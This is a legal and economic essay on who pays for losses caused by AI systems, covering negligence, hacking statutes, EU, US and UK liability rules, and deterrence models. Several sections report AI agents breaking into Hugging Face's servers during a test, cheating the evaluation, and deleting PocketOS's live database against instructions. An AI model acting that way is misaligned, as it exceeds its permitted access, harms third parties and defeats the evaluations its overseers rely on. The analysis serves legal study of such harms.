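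Hugging Face's main difficulty would be showing that it was owed a duty of care. The costs of an investigation and new credentials are mostly pure economic loss, and the company was not a party to the test. It could argue that taking control of its servers damaged its property, but that is as unsettled here as it was for PocketOS's deleted database. If the argument failed, Hugging Face could lose despite good evidence of carelessness and causation.

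This result would be hard to defend by citing the courts' fear of unlimited liability, because a court could limit the duty to the owners of systems that the agents entered. That would include Hugging Face and Modal Labs but exclude customers who could not use Hugging Face for a day. The judges in the California gas leak case found no boundary that clear. Ramakrishnan's proposed duty for AI developers would probably cover the break-in too, because a human who did the same thing on purpose would be committing a crime.

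### Trespass to computers

Hugging Face could avoid the economic loss rule by suing for trespass to chattels, the tort of intentionally interfering with someone's movable property. Courts have applied it to computers since the 1990s, but the California Supreme Court limited it in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003).

Kenneth Hamidi, a former Intel employee, sent six rounds of emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its staff. Intel complained that he had wasted employees' time and that its technicians had tried to block the messages. The court ruled for Hamidi, four to three. His emails had not damaged Intel's computers or impaired their functioning, and he had not breached any security to send them. The court also held that the cost of trying to block the emails did not count as the required injury, because otherwise anyone could create a claim by spending money to prevent an injury.

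Hugging Face has a much better case on harm. The agents broke into its servers, ran their own code and took control of at least one machine, which interferes with an owner's use of a computer far more than an unwanted email does. The agents also allegedly uploaded malicious files, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Hugging Face's case would be weaker where agents only copied files and the servers kept working normally.

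Intent is a bigger problem. Trespass requires someone to intend to interfere with the property, or to know that interference is practically certain, even if they mean no harm. OpenAI's staff intended to run a test on their own systems. By late June they had reason to worry that agents would reach outside computers, but knowing of a risk falls short of practical certainty. An employer can be liable for an employee's trespass without intending it, but only if the employee has committed a wrong, and the law does not recognise an AI agent as a person who can commit one.

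### Hacking statutes

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, is mostly a criminal statute but also lets victims sue. They can claim the cost of responding to an intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring systems if their losses reach $5,000 within a year. The Act suits Hugging Face's losses well because it makes this kind of pure economic loss recoverable.

But the Act requires intent, and its main provisions apply to someone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. The Act also rules out civil claims for the negligent design of software, so it would exclude a claim by Hugging Face based only on OpenAI having trained and contained its agents carelessly.

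In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled that an AI agent cannot itself violate the Act but the person behind it might, according to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026). This rule works well when a user tells an agent to enter a website that has banned it, but nobody at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face. If an agent's intention does not count and no person intended the intrusion, nobody has violated the Act, even if the intrusion was obvious.

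Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI was wilfully blind, meaning that someone there believed a break-in was very likely and deliberately avoided finding out. The public evidence points more to carelessness, because staff saw an alert and underestimated it. Internal messages could change that conclusion, but Hugging Face would probably have to sue to get them.

*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that lawyers and policymakers are debating whether to use this Act, consumer protection rules or new legislation, and that existing law may offer no clear answer. Negligence seems the most suitable basis for liability, because it depends on what a developer should have known. An intent requirement protects a developer that pays little attention to its agents, as long as its ignorance is not deliberate.

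### The lawsuit from a bystander

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward on 21 July, Hugging Face's CEO, Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reported that he did not plan to sue and wanted computing power instead.

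A New York nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. It alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack. It seeks an order stopping OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation, but no damages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

LASST relies on California's computer crime statute, which covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer without permission or causes such access. That statute lets the owners of computers sue, but LASST did not own any of Hugging Face's computers, so it sued under California's unfair competition law, as the nonprofits trying to halt frontier AI development later did. LASST says it lost money because it had to divert staff and resources to deal with the incident.

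The complaint also cites a California law that took effect on 1 January 2026. The law prevents a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. This only partly helps LASST, which must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that LASST alleges OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with "actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

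LASST's best evidence is that OpenAI switched off safeguards against hacking and gave its agents tasks they could not solve as intended. A court could reasonably call that reckless. It would have to go further to find that OpenAI knew its agents would enter other companies' computers.

The order might also accomplish little. Part of it would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers or causing such access, but the company denies it meant to do so in July. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz he hopes an injunction would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop AI. An order requiring specific precautions, such as stopping a test whenever an agent reaches the internet, would do this more directly.

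OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit". In mid-November, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent incident* (Farrell, 2026) reported a lawsuit over the same events, so LASST may not be the only plaintiff.

According to Kalish, the insurer Nippon Life has pointed the judge in its Chicago lawsuit to OpenAI's statements about the break-in, which describe models that inferred facts, pursued a goal and acted to cheat the evaluation. The insurer argues that these statements contradict OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a system that merely predicts words. The models and circumstances were different, so the statements do not prove that ChatGPT intended anything. But their use in court gives developers a reason to be careful about what they publish after an accident, and safety researchers depend on those reports.

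### Claims that leave no public record

When a company pays a complaint promptly, there is no judgment. If Air Canada had refunded C$650 when Moffatt first complained, the case would probably not have become public. A company that settles a lawsuit can usually keep the amount secret, as Character Technologies and Google did. Many chatbot users must also take disputes to private arbitration. OpenAI could have paid Hugging Face something without announcing it.

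Most losses probably never become claims. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible cases of problematic behaviour by AI agents. Compared with the handful of lawsuits, that number suggests that lawsuits are a poor guide to how often agents misbehave. The comparison doesn't show how often victims go without compensation, because many of the cases may have hurt nobody.

The results of the published cases could also mislead, because companies have good reason to settle claims they expect to lose and fight the ones they expect to win. If developers won nine out of ten judgments, an outsider would need data on complaints, refunds and settlements to tell whether they were privately paying most of the valid claims or hardly any.

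A single decision can still establish that a claim is possible. After *Moffatt*, a business that puts a chatbot on its website can expect to pay when the chatbot misquotes its prices to a customer. No comparable decision establishes what a developer owes when its agents break into a third party's computers. Hugging Face was the company best placed to obtain one, but it asked for computing power instead.

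## Statutes and reform proposals

A legislature can create a claim for pure economic loss in one sentence, as California's did for people who lose income after an oil spill. Few of the laws that now cover AI do this. Most either protect people who suffer injury or property damage, or leave enforcement to public officials, who may not obtain compensation for anyone.

### The European directive on defective products

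The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It imposes strict liability, so a claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

American and English courts have not settled whether AI is a product. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats all software as a product, including cloud software, and counts AI developers as manufacturers. Even a free chatbot is covered if a company supplies it commercially. Companies cannot limit this liability by contract, so a cap like the one in OpenAI's terms would not reduce it.

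The list of damage is much narrower. Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death or personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. Compensation includes the financial losses that follow from such damage, such as the baker's wages after the robot broke her arm. But according to one of the recitals, the numbered explanations at the front of the directive, pure economic loss does not trigger liability by itself, so the baker who received the wrong tax advice would recover nothing under the directive.

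The rule on data applies readily to AI agents. Suppose a woman asks an agent to tidy her laptop, it deletes ten years of family photographs, and a specialist charges €900 to restore them. She can claim the €900, unless she could have retrieved the photographs free of charge from a backup. She cannot claim for any business invoices the agent deletes. The recitals exclude data that people use for work, even if they also use it privately, because the drafters feared too many lawsuits. PocketOS could not claim for its deleted database, because it is a company and the data was for business. If an agent empties someone's bank account, it has probably not damaged or destroyed property, so the victim would have to rely on national law.

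Liability is less clear when a chatbot's advice injures someone. Under the recitals, information, such as the contents of an e-book, is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in 2021 of a newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot that calls a poisonous mushroom edible has also supplied information, but the software that produced the answer may be defective. Courts will have to decide whether to treat such cases as wrong information or as defective software.

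The directive makes proof much easier for the kinds of damage on the list. Once a claimant has a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume the product was defective if the developer doesn't. It must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use, as when a glass bottle explodes. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

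A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. None of them introduces partial damages, so someone who can show only a 30 percent chance that a defect hurt her would probably still recover nothing.

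A developer also escapes liability if it proves that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. The developer of a misaligned model might argue that no existing test could have detected the model's tendency to deceive. But the standard is what anyone could have discovered, so choosing not to test does not help a developer establish this defence.

### The directive that the EU withdrew

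The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have covered fault-based claims for any kind of loss that national law recognises, including pure economic loss in France, without creating a new duty of care. The British Columbia Law Institute's *Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2024) discusses the directive among proposals to rebalance the burden of proof. According to Ashurst's *AI* (2026), lawmakers have wrestled with AI liability without giving clear guidance.

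Its main provision would have required courts, under certain conditions, to presume that a developer's carelessness had affected a model's output. Suppose a developer skipped a legally required test, and its system gave a French student the wrong scholarship deadline. If she proved the breach, and the missing test was reasonably likely to have affected the answer, the court would have presumed that it did. She would still have had to prove that she lost the scholarship because of the answer. For systems outside the EU's high-risk category, the presumption would have applied only if the court found the link between the breach and the output excessively difficult to prove.

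The rule the developer broke also had to be meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The EU's AI Act mainly protects health, safety and fundamental rights, so many financial losses might not have qualified. A German student would have gained even less, because German negligence law does not cover purely financial loss.

### An American bill that covers financial injury

The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would go much further. Its definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury". Developers would be liable for harm caused by careless design, inadequate warnings or breaking an express promise about the product. They would also be strictly liable if the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous.

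The bill does not mention a duty of care. A claimant who proves carelessness, causation and a financial loss appears to have a complete case, so the bill would in effect abolish the economic loss rule for AI developers. That would help the baker, but it would also bring back the problem of unlimited liability from the California gas leak case. Courts would have to limit total liability through proximate cause, the rule that excludes remote consequences.

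Other provisions address obstacles that now stop many claims. The bill makes contract terms unenforceable if they waive rights, rule out a forum or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability. This would probably defeat the arbitration clauses, class action waivers and low liability caps in chatbot contracts. The bill's definition of a product's design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not easily argue that nobody designed a model's deception.

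The bill is less clear about whether companies can sue. Its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", and it counts corporations as persons. But the section that creates the right to sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. A company like Hugging Face might therefore suffer harm as the bill defines it and still be unable to sue. Claims for lost chances would also remain a problem, because claimants must prove their case on the balance of probabilities.

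The American Institute of Physics's tracking page for the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* (2025), lists no action after the bill's introduction on 29 September 2025.

### State laws on catastrophes and automated decisions

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses financial loss only to define a catastrophe. It requires large developers to plan for the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. To qualify, the incident must also involve a model that helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight. Those crimes include theft by false pretences, so a fraud in which a model took more than $1 billion in one incident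 would count, but a fall in share prices would not. Developers must report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also has a $1 billion threshold. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 counted damage to "rights in money or property", which would have covered pure economic loss more clearly. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's. Neither law lets victims sue for their losses, and the threshold is far above most financial harm. Pricing software that overcharged a million customers by $2 each would cause $2 million in losses, or 0.2 percent of the threshold.

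Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) addresses lost opportunities by regulating automated decisions about jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, healthcare and public benefits. If a company uses an automated system to turn someone down, it must explain the system's role within 30 days and tell the applicant how to find out who developed it. The applicant can also ask for a human to review the decision, where that is commercially reasonable.

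This information could help with a lawsuit, but the law creates no new right to sue. It replaced an earlier Act that had imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* explains that legislators dropped that duty. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 if the attorney general finishes the necessary rules in time.

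Its main liability rule requires courts to divide fault between the developer and the deployer in lawsuits over unlawful discrimination. Suppose a bank uses a lending tool as its developer intended, the tool discriminates, and an applicant's damages are $40,000. If the developer was 70 percent at fault, its share is $28,000. The developer cannot shift that share to the bank by contract, because the law voids such clauses. But the developer owes nothing under this rule if the bank used the tool in a way the developer had not intended, advertised or agreed to.

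This rule does not help an applicant whom the tool rejected because of an ordinary error. The law also does not cover a general-purpose chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for these decisions and its usage policy forbids them.

### The British statement

Britain has no general statute on AI liability. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its final statement on 7 July 2026 and concluded that existing English law can deal with harm from AI. The statement describes the law without changing it, so someone who suffers pure economic loss and has no contract with the defendant still needs a special relationship with them to recover that loss.

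Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) gives the example of a retailer that loses millions in sales because its AI system underestimates demand before Christmas. The retailer's claim would depend mainly on its contract with the supplier. According to HSF Kramer, the retailer would not have to prove carelessness if the supplier had guaranteed a level of accuracy. If the contract excluded lost profits, the retailer would probably have no good claim against anyone, because it is unlikely to have a special relationship with the developer of the underlying model.

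The final statement covers causation in more detail than the draft. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that a court may ask whether a company materially contributed to the damage, even if the damage might have happened anyway. This could help a claimant when a developer's weak model and a deployer's outdated records together produce a wrong answer. The draft also suggested that courts might extend the special rule for asbestos cases beyond personal injury. That would strengthen the claim of the shop owner who could not tell which of three models had written a tax guide, but applying a rule for cancer cases to tax advice would be a large step.

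The taskforce treats misaligned behaviour more strictly than misuse. Developers are unlikely to be liable when a criminal misuses their AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous. But they are likely to be liable for harm the AI causes by acting autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable. According to HSF Kramer, courts would also be slow to accept that a model's newly learned behaviour breaks the chain of causation. This would help Hugging Face prove causation under English law, but it would still need to establish a duty of care.

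Deceit is also hard to prove. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports that a company would be liable in deceit only if it knew enough about what the AI would say and intended people to act on it, or was reckless about whether it was true. For negligent statements, the taskforce would look at the company's choices in design, testing and deployment rather than the false answer alone.

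A court can also reduce a careless user's damages. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes an example in which a driver follows an AI system's route across tidal sands, despite knowing the danger, and then claims the cost of recovering the car.

English product liability law would not cover AI harms that are economic or probabilistic. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers AI in a physical product, such as a smart fridge, but probably not standalone software. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing the Act. Even if Parliament extended the Act to software, it would still cover only death, personal injury and property damage unless Parliament also changed the types of harm covered.

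### No-fault liability and market risk

In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (2026), Logue defends a distinction between physical and financial harm. For physical harm, Logue proposes a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation. Manufacturers and deployers would pay set benefits for every injury that arises from the use of AI, whether or not they were careless, and victims would lose the right to sue in state courts for those injuries.

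Logue gives three reasons. The company can reduce the risk most cheaply. Consumers have little incentive to choose safer products, partly because their health insurers do not charge more to people who use risky ones. The accidents that remain are independent enough of one another for the company to insure against them and include the cost in its price.

The last reason does not apply to investment advice, because a market crash hits everyone at once. If 100,000 clients of an AI adviser each lost $20,000 in a crash, a no-fault rule would make the adviser pay $2 billion even if its advice had been sensible. Logue would still hold advisers liable for carelessness and disloyalty, and strictly liable for failures in execution. A plausible example of such a failure is an agent that sells 1,000 shares when its user asked it to sell 100.

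This is a good argument against guaranteeing investments, but many financial losses have nothing to do with the market. A wrong scholarship deadline or a deleted database can cost someone as much in a boom as in a crash. Such losses might still be hard to insure because, as Clyde & Co points out, a defect in a widely used model can affect thousands of users at once. But a defect in self-driving car software could do the same, and Logue would include those cars in the no-fault scheme. Whether losses are independent of each other is therefore a better basis for deciding what the scheme should cover than whether they are physical.

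### Punitive damages for uninsurable risks

Weil would make AI developers strictly liable and also proposes punitive damages, which are sums beyond the victim's actual loss. He is concerned that the threat of a lawsuit deters too little when a disaster would be so large that the developer could never pay for it, because a company cannot lose more than it has. He would therefore let courts use punitive damages to charge for that risk earlier, in cases where a similar failure caused a smaller harm.

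Suppose a flaw in a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $100 million. If the same flaw is likely to produce ten smaller incidents that end in judgments, each judgment would include an extra $10 million in damages. Small financial losses would then matter far more to the developer, because each could reveal a more dangerous problem.

The calculation depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If the true chance were 1 in a million, the developer would pay a hundred times too much. American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's damages would be valid. An extra $10 million would be 33 times a $300,000 clean-up bill. The victim must also have a valid claim, and courts generally limit strict liability for dangerous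 activities to physical harm, so a break-in that caused only financial loss might not qualify without a new statute.

Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability gives too little weight to benefits that go to people other than the developer. Suppose a model brings the public $100 million in benefits, earns its developer $10 million and causes $20 million in harm that no reasonable precaution could prevent. A strictly liable developer would lose $10 million by releasing it, although the public would be better off. Under negligence law the developer could release it, because the benefits justify the risk.

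### Malfunction as evidence of carelessness

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but make carelessness easier to prove. Normally, a judge can end a case before it reaches the jury if the victim has no evidence of what the developer did wrong. American products liability law already makes an exception when a product fails in a way that suggests a defect, and Ramakrishnan would add a similar rule to negligence law. The case could reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model did something closely analogous to an intentional tort or crime, or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safe performance.

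The developer could still escape liability by persuading the jury that it had taken reasonable care, a defence that strict liability would not allow. The proposal resembles the EU's presumption for obvious malfunctions, but it is not limited to the types of damage listed in the directive. To cover pure economic loss, it would have to be combined with Ramakrishnan's proposed duty to guard against models that defraud people or commit similar wrongs.

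This rule would have mattered a great deal if the Hugging Face intrusion had left no record of earlier warnings. The company could have relied on the break-in itself, because a human who did the same thing would have committed a crime. PocketOS could argue that an agent that deletes a live database against instructions clearly violates expectations of safe performance. A single wrong tax rate would be a weaker case, since most users know chatbots make mistakes. The rule would therefore put more pressure on developers to prevent misaligned behaviour than to prevent ordinary error.

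It would also make a developer's internal records less important to the victim's case. This might slightly reduce the incentive to avoid testing, but a developer that found a problem and released the model anyway would still look worse to a jury than one that found nothing. Ramakrishnan thinks no change to liability rules can adequately fix this defect. He concludes that liability after the event is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", and wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' work in advance.

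### Remedies that need no proof of individual loss

None of these proposals would do much to help a customer who has lost $2. Legislatures can deal with such losses by setting statutory damages, a fixed sum for each violation. American copyright law normally sets a minimum of $750 for each infringed work, and the author does not have to prove a lost sale. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works.

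There is no comparable fixed sum for bad advice from a chatbot, and choosing one would be hard. If a law awarded $100 to each of a million customers whom a shop's pricing software had overcharged by $2, the shop would owe $100 million for taking $2 million. That might be reasonable if shops were caught only once in 50 times, but excessive if they were usually caught. Even with a fixed sum, plaintiffs in American federal courts must still have suffered concrete harm, as the credit report case showed.

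Civil penalties go to the state, and officials can often seek them without showing that anybody lost money. Under Colorado's new law, they can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. But until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation that it can still correct, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. A company that breaks the law once through carelessness can therefore wait until the attorney general notices, fix the problem and pay no penalty.

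Regulators can also order refunds or obtain them through settlements. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order requiring DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000. The Commission alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. Customers did not have to prove that the service had harmed their legal cases.

A refund normally returns the price of the service, not the loss it caused. Like the caps in chatbot contracts, it could leave a user with most of the cost of bad tax advice. A user of a free chatbot would get no refund.

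## What economic models predict about deterrence

A developer that pays for only part of the harm it causes may still take every worthwhile precaution, if the precautions are cheap enough. Since the 1970s, economists have used simple mathematical models to work out when that happens.

### The basic model

Much of the theory comes from Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School, whose *Liability for Accidents* (2005) starts with a firm that spends *x* on care. An accident happens with probability *p(x)*, which falls as *x* rises, and causes harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p(x)h*, the firm's spending plus victims' expected losses.

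Suppose a million people each follow one recommendation from an AI system. A careful developer checks every recommendation against current data, at $4 each, and 1 percent are still wrong. A careless developer skips the checks, and 2 percent are wrong. Each error costs a user $1,000. The checks cost $4 million in total and prevent 10,000 errors and $10 million of harm, so they leave society $6 million better off.

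Under strict liability, the developer pays for every error, which comes to $20 million without the checks and $10 million with them. It buys the checks because they save $10 million and cost $4 million. Under negligence, a court with perfect information would find the developer careless if it skipped the checks. The developer can avoid all liability by spending $4 million on them, so it buys them under this rule too.

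### How much people use the system

Strict liability and negligence have different effects on how much people engage in a risky activity. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) gives the example of drivers who always take due care. Under negligence, they never pay for the accidents that still happen, so they drive on a whim even when the risk to pedestrians outweighs the pleasure.

In the AI example, a checked recommendation costs society $14, which is $4 for the check plus an expected loss of $10 from a 1 percent chance of losing $1,000. Under strict liability, a competitive developer has to charge for both, so people buy only recommendations worth at least $14 to them. Under negligence, the price covers only the $4, so if the errors hurt strangers, people will buy even a recommendation worth only $5 to them.

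If the errors hurt the users themselves, the result depends on what users believe. Those who know the risk will count the missing $10 as part of the price. Those who think the system errs once in 1,000 uses will add only $1 and use it too much. Strict liability corrects this because the price then includes the true risk, whatever users believe.

If users could see each developer's error rate, liability would be unnecessary, because they would pay up to $10 more for the careful system and the checks cost only $4. But if users know only the industry's average, a careful developer cannot charge more than a careless one, so no developer buys the checks. Publishing error rates could therefore partly replace liability for paying customers. It would do much less to protect a stranger whose servers an agent breaks into, because the stranger did not choose the agent.

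Under strict liability, users who expect full compensation have less reason to check important answers themselves. Courts can award careless users lower damages, but that does not stop people from relying on the system too often. Shavell proves that no liability rule based only on care and harm gives both sides the right incentives for both care and level of activity. Strict liability is the better choice when the developer's level of activity matters more than the user's.

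Courts generally reserve strict liability for dangerous activities that are also uncommon. Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that they should drop the second condition. That would matter for AI, since an activity that over a billion people take part in can hardly count as uncommon. However, Shavell's model leaves out benefits to the wider public, which are the basis of Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability.

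### The 50 percent line

Negligence deters only if a careless developer has to pay, which depends on how courts define causation. Courts could hold the careless developer liable for any loss that users would have avoided by never using the system. All 20,000 would then have a claim, and the developer would owe $20 million. Shavell mostly uses this definition because courts often cannot tell what would have happened with proper care.

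But AI claimants may have to show that their loss would not have happened if the developer had been careful. Of the 20,000 users who received a wrong recommendation, 10,000 would have received one anyway, and nobody can tell which. Each user's loss is therefore exactly 50 percent likely to be due to carelessness. Because the law requires a likelihood above 50 percent, every claim would fail, and the developer would skip the checks and save $4 million.

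If the careless error rate is 2.1 percent instead, the probability rises to 52 percent and all 21,000 victims win. The developer pays $21 million for $11 million of extra harm. Under negligence, this overpayment is harmless as long as courts judge carelessness correctly, because a careful developer pays nothing. But if a court wrongly required a precaution that cost $15 million and prevented only $11 million of harm, the developer would take it to avoid paying $21 million.

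The threshold also creates the wrong incentive. A developer with a 2.1 percent error rate can avoid the whole $21 million by reducing the rate to 2 percent, but gains nothing more by reducing it to 1 percent.

Proportional liability removes this cliff. Shavell analysed it in 1985 and gives a short proof in the later survey. Let *c* be the probability of harm from other causes and *p* the probability that the defendant causes it. When harm occurs, the defendant's share of the probability is *p*/(*c* + *p*), and it pays that fraction of *h*. Harm occurs with probability *c* + *p*, so the expected payment is

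(*c* + *p*) × *p*/(*c* + *p*) × *h* = *ph*,

which is exactly the harm the defendant can expect to cause. In the AI example, the errors of a careful system play the part of the other causes, so *c* and *p* are both 1 percent. The careless developer pays 20,000 users $500 each, or $10 million, and therefore buys the checks.

However, the court needs a good estimate of a careful system's error rate. If the developer persuades the court that this rate would be 1.8 percent, each victim receives only $100. The developer then pays $2 million in total, and skipping the checks is again profitable. Any estimate above 1.6 percent has this effect, and the developer usually has the best data for estimating the rate.

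### Victims who never claim

The example so far assumes that every victim sues. If only 10 percent do so under proportional liability, the developer pays 2,000 users $500 each, or $1 million. That is less than the $4 million the checks cost, so the developer does better to skip them. It pays for the checks only if at least 40 percent of victims sue. Under the economic loss rule, the developer owes nothing however many people sue.

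| Rule | Paid if careless | Paid if careful | Saved by checks costing $4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Negligence, balance of probabilities (2% careless error rate) | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Negligence, balance of probabilities (2.1%) | $21 million | $0 | $21 million |
| Negligence, proportional liability | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |
| Negligence, proportional liability, 10% of victims claim | $1 million | $0 | $1 million |
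| Economic loss rule | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A victim decides whether to sue by comparing the likely award with the cost of suing, and has no reason to consider how the threat of lawsuits affects developers. Shavell gives an example in which $1 of care would reduce the chance of a $100 loss from certainty to 1 percent, but suing costs $200. Nobody sues, so nobody takes care, and society loses $100 each time. If victims could be relied on to sue anyway, the expected cost would fall to $4, including the lawsuits. Customers whom a shop overcharges by $2 each have the same problem, because suing would cost each of them more than they could recover.

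Lawsuits can also cost more than they are worth. Shavell cites several estimates that the liability system spends at least a dollar on administration for every dollar a victim receives. Under strict liability, even the careful developer faces 10,000 claims a year. The checks are worth a net $6 million to society, so society would be better off without the lawsuits if each claim costs the two sides and the courts more than $600 in total.

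Paying victims a fixed amount from a table would save money compared with measuring each loss precisely. A developer that chooses its precautions before it knows who will be hurt responds to the average loss, so fixed payments would deter it about as well as 20,000 separate hearings. This would suit chatbot users, whose individual losses are hard to combine in a class action. Shavell similarly argues that when courts exclude losses as too speculative, a rough estimate may give better incentives than counting them as zero.

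Another remedy is to award higher damages to the victims who do sue. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that courts should ordinarily add punitive damages if, and only if, a wrongdoer has a significant chance of escaping liability. If the chance of having to pay is one in ten, damages should be ten times the normal sum. In the example, 2,000 users would receive $5,000 each, and the developer would again owe $10 million.

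The right multiplier is hard to find, partly because larger awards attract more claims. If 30 percent of victims sued for $5,000 each, the developer would owe $30 million. Paying the extra to the state as a fine would avoid this problem, but victims would then have little reason to sue over $500.

American law is a further obstacle. *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages* (Sharkey, 2013) reports that the U.S. Supreme Court has all but rejected deterrence as a reason for punitive damages and emphasises punishment instead, although states keep some freedom to pursue deterrence. Damages meant to punish reflect how badly the defendant behaved, but the economic argument bases them on how likely the defendant was to escape liability. A developer whose agent quietly overcharges people may have been only mildly careless, but on the economic argument it should pay a large multiple of the harm because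 few victims will notice.

### Losses that are someone else's gain

The calculations above assume that each $1,000 loss makes society $1,000 poorer, which is often untrue of pure economic loss. The legal economist William Bishop used this point to defend the economic loss rule in *Economic Loss in Tort* (1982). In *The Economic Loss Problem* (1982), Rizzo called Bishop's article important but complained that its many qualifications could make the main argument very unclear.

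Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells people that a shoe shop is closed on Saturday, and 100 of them buy their shoes from a rival. The first shop loses $4,000 in profit and the rival gains $4,000. The only loss to society is the customers' longer walk, valued at perhaps $200. Holding the developer liable for the shop's full $4,000 loss would deter too much, because the developer would then be willing to spend $1,000 on checking opening hours to prevent $200 of harm to society.

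*Core of Pure Economic Loss* (Dari-Mattiacci and Schäfer, 2005) answers that the loss to society is often larger than this suggests. The first shop's staff and premises stand idle, and the rival may have to spend more to serve the extra customers. If the rival pays $1,500 in overtime, its gain falls to $2,500 and the social loss rises from $200 to $1,700. A bakery would lose more than a shoe shop because unsold bread goes stale, while unsold shoes can still be sold on Monday.

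The same reasoning applies to the student who missed a scholarship deadline. The chance she lost was worth $5,000 to her, but the funder presumably gave the money to somebody else. Society lost only the work she put into her application and, if she was the best candidate, the extra benefit of funding her instead of the winner. This weakens the deterrence case for paying her $5,000, but it doesn't affect whether she deserves compensation, a question outside the models.

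In the million-user example, if more than 60 percent of each loss is another person's gain, the checks prevent less than $4 million of net harm to society and are not worth their cost. A developer that owed $10 million would still buy them.

This is a good reason to limit damages in some cases, but a poor defence of the rule courts apply, because that rule does not depend on whether anyone else gained. Gómez and Ruiz (2002), in *The Plural -and Misleading- Notion of Economic Loss in Tort*, accept that liability should equal the loss to society, and conclude that denying recovery makes sense in some groups of cases but not in others. *Liability for Pure Financial Loss* also uses economic models to identify cases where the rule against recovery leads to inefficient results.

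Misaligned behaviour often causes real losses to society. When agents broke into Hugging Face, any hours that engineers spent containing the intrusion were lost to other work, and no rival business gained them. Money that an agent obtains by fraud does go to someone else, but an economist need not count a swindler's gain as a benefit to society. Allowing such gains would also encourage more fraud and force everybody to spend more on protection. The case for restraint is therefore much weaker for fraud and break-ins than for the shoe shop.

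### Developers that cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Such a person takes too little care and is too willing to start a risky activity.

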